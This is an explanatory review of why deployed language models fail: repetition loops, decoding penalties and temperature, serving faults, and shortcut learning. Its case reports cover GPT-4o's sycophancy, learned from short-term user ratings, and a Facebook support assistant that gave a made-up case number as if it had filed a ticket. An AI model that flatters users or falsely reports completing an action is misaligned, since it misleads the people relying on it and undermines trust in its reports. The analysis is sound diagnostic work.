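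They tested the count on 24 requests for structured text, such as tables and JSON, with 15 outputs per request from each of five models. The totals for 1,800 outputs at each setting were:

| Decoder | Outputs with a loop | Loops that ran to the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count | 34 | 0 |
| With the count alone | 92 | 1 |

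Loops still form with the count, but they end after a few copies. The answers improved much less than the loop counts did. Qwen3-4B produced 34% of the requested items with the default settings, 41% with DRY and 38% with both penalties. A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens raised the share to 53%, although 22 of the 360 outputs still looped until they hit the length limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same penalty lowered the share from 66% to 63%.

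### The cost to reasoning and copying

A mathematical derivation has to reuse expressions, but DRY starts penalising a match after two tokens. Chen and Wang measured the effect on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

| Model and test | Default accuracy | Change with DRY | Change with DRY and the count | Change with the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −2.1 | −0.6 |
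| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −10.8 | −1.0 |

In one answer, Qwen3-4B correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but then gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its result. Many of its other lost answers ran out of tokens before reaching a result. Accuracy returned to about the default level when the researchers replaced DRY's length-based penalty with the count, so the length-based penalty caused the losses.

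DRY's developers found no such drop in accuracy on Llama-3-70B, which scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger, their problems were easier than those in MATH-500, and their version searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches. When Chen and Wang tried that shorter range, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its default accuracy. The shorter range therefore explains only part of the difference, and neither team tested how the drop changes with model size on the harder problems.

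Results were even worse when the task required exact repetition. When a prompt asked for a sentence or verse several times, success fell from over 90% to about 10% with DRY. In another test, where each record had to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens, the models began adding extra spaces to later copies, which avoided the match but made the records wrong. On a stricter set of 160 copying attempts per model, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times by default, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count alone.

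### Temperature as a remedy

Raising the temperature doesn't target repeated text, so it avoids these particular harms, but it makes less probable tokens more likely, including wrong ones. Chen and Wang's structured prompts allow a comparison in which only the temperature changed, with no truncation or penalty.

| Model | Temperature | Loops to the limit, of 360 | Requested items produced | Valid JSON |
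|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 53 | 30% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 24 | 40% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 40 | 65% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0 | 47% | 9% |

The higher temperature eliminated Llama's endless loops, but its answers became less complete and far fewer were valid JSON. Qwen3-4B wrote more complete lists but produced valid JSON slightly less often. The JSON figures come from only 45 outputs each, so the small change for Qwen could be chance.

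When top-p leaves only one token to choose from, a higher temperature can add alternatives only if the decoder applies it before top-p. Hugging Face's Transformers library does so by default, but llama.cpp doesn't. In Transformers, with top-p at 0.9, a token needs an original probability of at least 0.964 to be the only choice at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 0.9 at a temperature of 1.

In graph experiments, Pipis and colleagues showed that a higher temperature can free a model from a loop but doesn't teach it the missing step, so the model takes longer to reach the goal. They therefore consider temperature a reasonable fix when learning errors are small, but a stopgap when the errors are large.

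Someone who only needs a correct answer may accept a longer search. In the graph task, the model can always go back and try again. An agent that sends a message or deletes a file may not get a second attempt, so for it random exploration is a much worse substitute for knowing the right step.

### Missing facts and learned shortcuts

Changes to decoding work best when the model gives a good continuation a reasonable probability but ranks the loop higher. A penalty can then bring the good continuation to the top. But lowering one token's score doesn't change how the remaining tokens compare. Suppose a model listing television episodes gives 0.90 to a title it has already repeated, 0.05 to another wrong title and 0.005 to the right one. The other wrong title stays ten times as probable as the right one, however strong the penalty on the repeated title.

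On prompts for long factual lists, a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 reduced the number of answers in which the unedited Gemma 4 31B model repeated itself until it reached the length limit from 26 to 13 out of 48. But the number in which it kept correcting itself until the limit rose from 6 to 17, so only two more answers finished. The penalty helped the Gemma 4 26B model more, raising the number of finished answers from 14 to 29, though a finished list may still contain wrong titles.

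Samplers and penalties can do even less about shortcuts. A wrong label or an invented birthplace usually contains no repetition to penalize. Temperature can change such an answer, but it can change correct answers too. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong label and 0.05 to the right one, a temperature of 2 raises the right label's probability to 0.19. When the model assigns 0.95 to the right label, the same temperature raises the chance of a mistake to 0.19. An answer based on a shortcut and an answer based on knowledge can have identical next-token distributions, so no rule that uses only those distributions can correct the first without affecting the second.

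## Reports from deployed systems

When a deployed system writes something useless, engineers often have to infer the cause from only the output and a complaint. The published cases include loops, one probable shortcut, several serving faults and a content filter. Most of the accounts come from the companies that ran the systems, which can see logs and source code that outsiders can't, but also have an interest in how the explanation sounds.

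### Loops in a code-reading system

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), all of Shenzhen Sunline Tech, describe repetitive loops in the output of a system that explains the source code of banking software, in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*. For each type of bank transaction, a model reads the code, lists the functions it calls, states the business rules in ordinary language and writes a flowchart in PlantUML, a text format. The system processes transactions in batches of 20.

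Some batches took several times as long as usual. According to the logs, the model had repeated itself until it reached the token limit, in one of three ways:

- After writing sensible rules for lifting restrictions on an account, it went through the same six rules again and again, giving each a new number.
- In a list of function calls that should have had six lines, it wrote the same name on line after line.
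- At the end of a flowchart, it kept writing "endif", the line that closes a condition.

The flowchart is an example of correct repetition turning into a loop. Seven nested conditions need seven "endif" lines in a row, so the first seven copies are right, but by then self-reinforcement makes an eighth more likely.

Wang and colleagues report that a normal run took about 28 minutes. In one deployment, 8 of 10 runs had loops and took 100 to 160 minutes. In another, 3 of 4 runs had loops and took 40 to 70 minutes. The paper gives 28 minutes both as the time for a single transaction and as the baseline for a batch of 20, but the batch reading fits its other figures better. If each function needs one call of each kind to the model, each function takes 10 to 28 seconds. In 28 minutes, the model would then process about three to eight functions in each of 20 transactions, or at least 60 in a single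 transaction.

The team blames greedy decoding for the loops, and tested this by changing the decoder while keeping the same model. With greedy decoding, 17 of 22 runs had loops. With a beam search of width five, none of 20 runs did when the search stopped as soon as it had five finished candidates. Without this early stop, 6 of 10 runs had loops. The decoder therefore contributed to the problem.

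The model contributed too, because further training also removed most of the loops. The team used direct preference optimization, with rejected answers that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The reported loop rate for lists of function calls fell from 60% to 2%. However, the test set had only 25 cases, so a single loop would make the rate 4%, and the 2% can't come from one pass through the set. The paper also presents 77.3% as a theoretical prediction of the loop rate under greedy decoding. This is exactly the rate in the 22 runs, so the team may have fitted the theory to the data.

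While working on these remedies, the team also discovered that FastChat, the program that sent requests to the model server, wasn't passing on the sampling settings correctly. Someone who tried a repetition penalty through FastChat could have seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that penalties don't work on this model.

### What loops cost a document reader

An article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reports how much time loops add when models read documents. According to the summary on daily.dev, fewer than 3% of requests increased total batch time by over 42%. The figures match those in *DharmaOCR*, by Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who work for Dharma-AI. The company develops models that read text from images and promotes them partly on their low loop rates, so it benefits if customers worry about loops.

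The researchers ran the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three collections of pages, using greedy decoding and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The server handled up to 30 requests at once. They recorded when each request started and finished, and identified loops by reading the outputs that reached the limit. They estimated how long each collection would have taken if every looping request had lasted as long as the average non-looping one.

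| Collection | Observed time | Estimated time without loops | Time saved by removing loops | Time added by loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 42% | 74% |

The 42% is the estimated time saving in the worst of three collections. Loops added 74% to the time that collection would have taken without them, and 11% and 4% in the other two.

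Much of the loss in the third collection comes at the end of the batch. All the ordinary requests finished almost three minutes before the last loops did, so most of the server's 30 places were empty during that time. A service with a steady stream of requests would fill those places and lose much less.

The service would still have to pay for the extra tokens that loops produce. If an ordinary answer has 800 tokens and 3% of answers loop until they reach 8,192, the average answer has 1,022 tokens, and the service generates 28% more text than it would without loops.

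Loops may also slow other people's requests, because the cache for a long loop takes up memory that those requests could use. Ordinary requests took on average 34%, 71% and 15% longer in the three collections while at least one loop was running. Some of this difference could arise without any slowdown, because a long request is more likely than a short one to overlap with a loop.

Cardoso and colleagues also measured loop rates on their own benchmark of 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Their two finished models looped on two pages and one page, respectively. Preference training with loops among the rejected answers lowered the rate in all five models they tried, but the largest reduction, 88%, was from eight pages to one. They report that their models looped less than commercial systems, but their results table doesn't include loop rates for those systems.

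### Repeated steps in a chain of agents

In the Sunline and Dharma-AI systems, a loop wasted time within one answer. A loop can spread in a chain of agents, because one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt.

LlamaIndex's *Engineering Insights* describes two outages of LlamaParse, a service that uses several models in sequence to turn documents into clean text. In the first outage, models kept writing blank lines, spaces or stock phrases until they reached a limit. Other steps held their network connections open while they waited for these outputs, so the system ran short of connections, and jobs without repetitive output were delayed too.

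The company gives the example of an agent that returns 500 blank lines. The next agent has to process them all and may start writing blank lines itself, as Xu and colleagues' experiments with pasted copies suggest.

LlamaIndex says that reasoning models made the problem much worse, which fits the benchmark results, but it gives no counts. It considered repetition penalties but did not try them, because a document may contain repeated text that the service has to preserve. It now limits the length and duration of each step, stops an output when it detects repetition, removes excess blank space between agents, and retries failed requests with a different temperature or model.

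The second outage happened at about the same time but had a different cause. Model providers use filters to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted text. Customers often give LlamaParse laws, technical standards and other widely published documents, and the filters cut off some legitimate extracts. Agents later in the chain received an incomplete answer or none, and crashed.

LlamaParse then retried the blocked requests, which could overload the model providers' systems. Retries multiply when several layers of software each have their own retry rule. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one blocked request can lead to 27 calls. An operator would see the same step repeating, as in a loop, but ordinary program code would be causing the repetition. In Li and Zhao's refusing agents, the model and the software both contributed to the repetition.

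Providers return a code for the reason an output ended, which helps to distinguish the two outages. A content-filter code is direct evidence of filtering, but a length-limit code is weaker evidence of a loop because a long document can reach the limit without repetition.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version because the new one was overly flattering or agreeable.

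OpenAI meant the GPT-4o update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. According to its explanation, reproduced in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

Shortcut learning is a plausible explanation for this. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, and good answers usually do. Praise also pleases people and is much easier to produce than a better answer, so a model trained on these ratings could learn to praise users. This would fit the experiments on human preferences.

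The other possibility is that the model learned exactly what the ratings rewarded. If the aim of training was immediate approval, a flattering model achieved it, and the mistake was choosing that aim. OpenAI could break a shortcut by adding examples in which the flattering answer gets the lower score, but to correct the aim it would have to reward something other than immediate approval. Its announced plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction is closer to correcting the aim.

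The flattery appeared with one update, and OpenAI is in a good position to know what it changed, so the update very probably caused it. It's less certain which part of the update was responsible. The clearest test would be to train the same update again without the user ratings and compare the two models.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users noticed the problem soon after the release. It also covers a longer explanation published in early May, in which OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality problems the same way it tests for other safety risks.

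### Three serving faults in Claude

Anthropic eventually traced the August 2025 problems with Claude to three separate faults in the systems that ran the models.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers set up for long prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Once a conversation went to the wrong server, it usually stayed there, so some users received many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

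The second was the misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code. A programmer who saw one would have had little reason to suspect the server, since models also make coding mistakes when everything is working.

The third fault affected the choice of the next token, and it developed in several steps:

1. Claude is too large for one chip, so its probabilities are spread over many. To apply top-p sampling, the software has to find the most probable tokens across all of them.
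2. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chips, converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared.
3. In December 2024, engineers noticed this at a temperature of 0 and added a workaround.
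4. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new code that corrected the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
5. The workaround had also been hiding another bug. The software used a fast, approximate search for the top tokens, and for some model configurations and some numbers of simultaneous requests, this search returned completely wrong results.

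Suppose a model receives the text "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97, "a" 0.012 and all other tokens 0.018 together. If "Paris" drops out of the candidates, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities, and "a" rises to 0.40. The output looks like the result of sampling at a high temperature, but lowering the temperature wouldn't help, because even greedy decoding would choose "a".

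The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers' debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug and sent it to the compiler's developers. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors.

This is strong evidence that the bug existed, but how far the bug explains users' complaints depends on the model. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the bug. The engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution.

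Benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company's first public explanation, posted on September 9 on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults, both resolved. On September 12, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and its full account on September 17 described three faults.

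### A support assistant that invented a case number

KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* is about Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video maker in Washington State who had trouble getting paid for his content on Facebook. He needed to change the name on his page to his legal name. He says that Facebook's AI support assistant took him in circles for days and that he sent dozens of messages without getting an answer.

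When a user asked for a person, the assistant said it was passing on his case and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had deliberately misled him by claiming to have created a ticket. It agreed and said it had made up the number.

The confession is weak evidence of what happened. The assistant generated it the same way as its other replies, in response to a question that already contained the accusation. A sycophantic model might have agreed with it even if the ticket had been real.

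Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that chatbots learn to satisfy users, and that inventing a ticket number counts as success if it satisfies the user. On this account, the assistant learned the shortcut of sounding as if it had solved the problem. But a model could produce a case number without being trained to satisfy users, because support conversations often contain one after a request for help. Or the assistant may have tried to create a ticket and received no error when the software failed.

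The logs could distinguish between these explanations by showing whether the assistant was able to create tickets, whether it tried, and what the software returned. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to three requests for comment.

The assistant's repetition over several days is just as hard to explain. Each reply followed a new message from the user, so this was not a single output that repeated until it reached a limit. If the assistant could not change a page name or contact a person, any model in its place might have kept repeating the same suggestions.

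### The cases compared

The last column of the table rates how well the evidence supports the stated cause, not how likely it is that the symptom occurred.

| Case | Symptom | Stated cause | Who established it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-reading system | Repeated rules, names and "endif" lines | Loops under greedy decoding | Wang and colleagues, by changing the decoder and retraining the model | High for loops, moderate for the reported rates |
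| Document reading | Outputs that repeated until the limit | Loops | Cardoso and colleagues, by reading the outputs | High for loops, low for the same cost elsewhere |
| LlamaParse, first outage | Blank lines, long waits | Loops that used up connections | LlamaIndex, from its own investigation | Moderate |
| LlamaParse, second outage | Missing or shortened text, crashes | Providers' content filters, then retries | LlamaIndex, from its own investigation | Moderate to high |
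| GPT-4o update | Flattery and agreement | Too much weight on short-term feedback | OpenAI, from its own review | High for the update, moderate for a shortcut |
| Claude, routing | Poorer answers for some users | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Anthropic, from its own investigation | High |
| Claude, corrupted output | Foreign characters, syntax errors | Server misconfiguration | Anthropic, which withdrew the change | High |
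| Claude, token selection | Degraded answers | Bug that dropped the top token | Anthropic, with a program that reproduced it | High for Haiku 3.5, low for Sonnet 4 |
| Facebook support | Circular replies, invented case number | None from Meta | Nobody | Unknown |

### Why similar symptoms can have different causes

Different causes can have the same effect on a model's text. For instance, an unlikely word can appear because the sampling temperature is high, because a fault has raised that word's probability, or because a fault has removed all the better choices.

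Text in the wrong script may have different causes in different systems. In Claude, it came from a server fault. *Gemma 4 multi-turn greedy degeneration under a letter-level constraint*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes a similar symptom in Google's Gemma 4. When the user asked for a poem built around the letter "s", the model began fluently, tried to correct itself, and then fell into repeated phrases, mixed scripts and stray symbols. The likely cause is degeneration under greedy decoding on a task that demands repetition, but this is one unconfirmed report, and a serving fault could have contributed.

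Even during a known fault, it can be impossible to tell what caused a particular bad answer. Suppose a faulty server handles 1% of all requests and puts foreign characters into 1% of its answers, while healthy servers do so in 0.01% of theirs. Out of a million answers, about 100 with foreign characters will come from the faulty server and 99 from the healthy ones. If a user reports such an answer, the chance that it came from the faulty server is only about 50%.

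Engineers can check for a serving fault by repeating the request on other hardware. If the problem disappears, the server is the likely cause. The corrupted output in Claude, for example, did not affect customers who used the model through other companies' platforms. If the fault is intermittent, engineers need to repeat the request several times, because a single repeat may succeed by chance.

### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

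A failure rate is the number of bad answers divided by the total number of answers, and most incident reports give neither number. Anthropic's figures are unusually precise, but they count requests that went to the wrong server, not answers that users would have judged bad.

The apparent size of a problem can also depend on whether requests or people are counted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong server, although the error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who made 50 requests would have a 33% chance of being affected at least once. This calculation is only an illustration, because the actual errors were more common later and clustered in particular conversations.

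The same applies to the code-reading system, where loops affected about three quarters of the batches. A batch of 20 transactions with five functions each would need about 320 calls to the model. If loops occurred independently, a loop in 0.5% of calls would affect about 80% of batches.

Published incidents aren't a representative sample of failures. Companies are more likely to write about a failure when many people have noticed it and engineers have explained it. Loops are also easy to detect automatically, because they run to the length limit and use a lot of computing time. An answer based on a shortcut has a normal length and reads well, so these checks don't detect it. Loops and serving faults are therefore probably overrepresented among published cases, even if shortcuts are more common in use.

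Surveys can estimate how often AI fails to help customers, but they may not show why. KIRO 7 cites a survey of 20,000 people by the data firm Qualtrics, which found that almost one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. Those customers may have seen no benefit because the chatbot got stuck in a loop, gave a false answer, or could not change a company policy.

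A reliable estimate of how often each cause occurs would require a random sample of requests, people to judge the answers, and an investigation of each failure. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten failures, too few for a precise estimate. Companies could reduce the work by checking every output that reaches the length limit, but this would find the loops and miss most failures caused by shortcut learning.
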